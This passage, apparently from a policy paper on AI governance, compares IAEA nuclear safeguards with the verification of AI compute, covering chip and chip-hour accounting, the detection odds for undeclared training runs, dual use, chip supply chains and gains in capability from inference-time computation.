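A compute regime could copy the IAEA's practice of deriving its goals from the time a violator needs, but it would have to revise them much more often. The significant quantities in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics. The compute needed for a given capability may fall by a factor of three a year, according to the estimate cited earlier. If the same were true of plutonium, the significant quantity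 would shrink from 8 kg to 33 grams in five years, far below the measurement error at any large plant.

Nuclear accounting methods also apply to compute, but chips and chip-hours have to be treated differently. Accelerators are separate items with serial numbers, so the number unaccounted for should be zero, as with fuel rods. Chip-hours are more like plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which is measured with some error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a typical error of 1 per cent in the verifiers' monthly accounts would be 720,000 H100-hours. An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would use almost ten times that and would be easy to detect. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use slightly less than the typical error, and the verifiers would have about a 25 per cent chance of detecting it at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

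An inspector can weigh the plutonium left at the end of the year, but a chip-hour is gone once someone has used it, and only records or sensor readings can show what it was used for. Nuclear material also emits radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Chips emit no distinctive radiation, and a chip that has trained a prohibited model looks the same as one that has served customers. A late inspection is therefore much less useful for compute, unless the chip has kept a trustworthy record.

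Late discovery is also worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because it would be harder to be sure that every copy of a trained model had been removed. Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme after a decade, but before Iraq had built a weapon, and by early 1994 no weapon-usable material was left in the country.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider civilian use a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons, since sarin has no civilian use, while the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI differs less from nuclear technology in this respect, because enrichment plants can make both reactor fuel and weapons material. But inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, and they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a training run will be.

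Compute should be easier to monitor than uranium in one respect. Almost all advanced accelerators depend on a few companies whose output regulators could count, whereas Iraq obtained some of its unreported uranium from its own phosphate ore. This advantage would shrink if more countries learned to make such chips, or if violators needed fewer of them.

A regime based on compute thresholds could also detect every prohibited training run and still miss a large increase in what AI systems can do. Daley points out that models can gain new capabilities by using more computation when they answer questions, without another training run.
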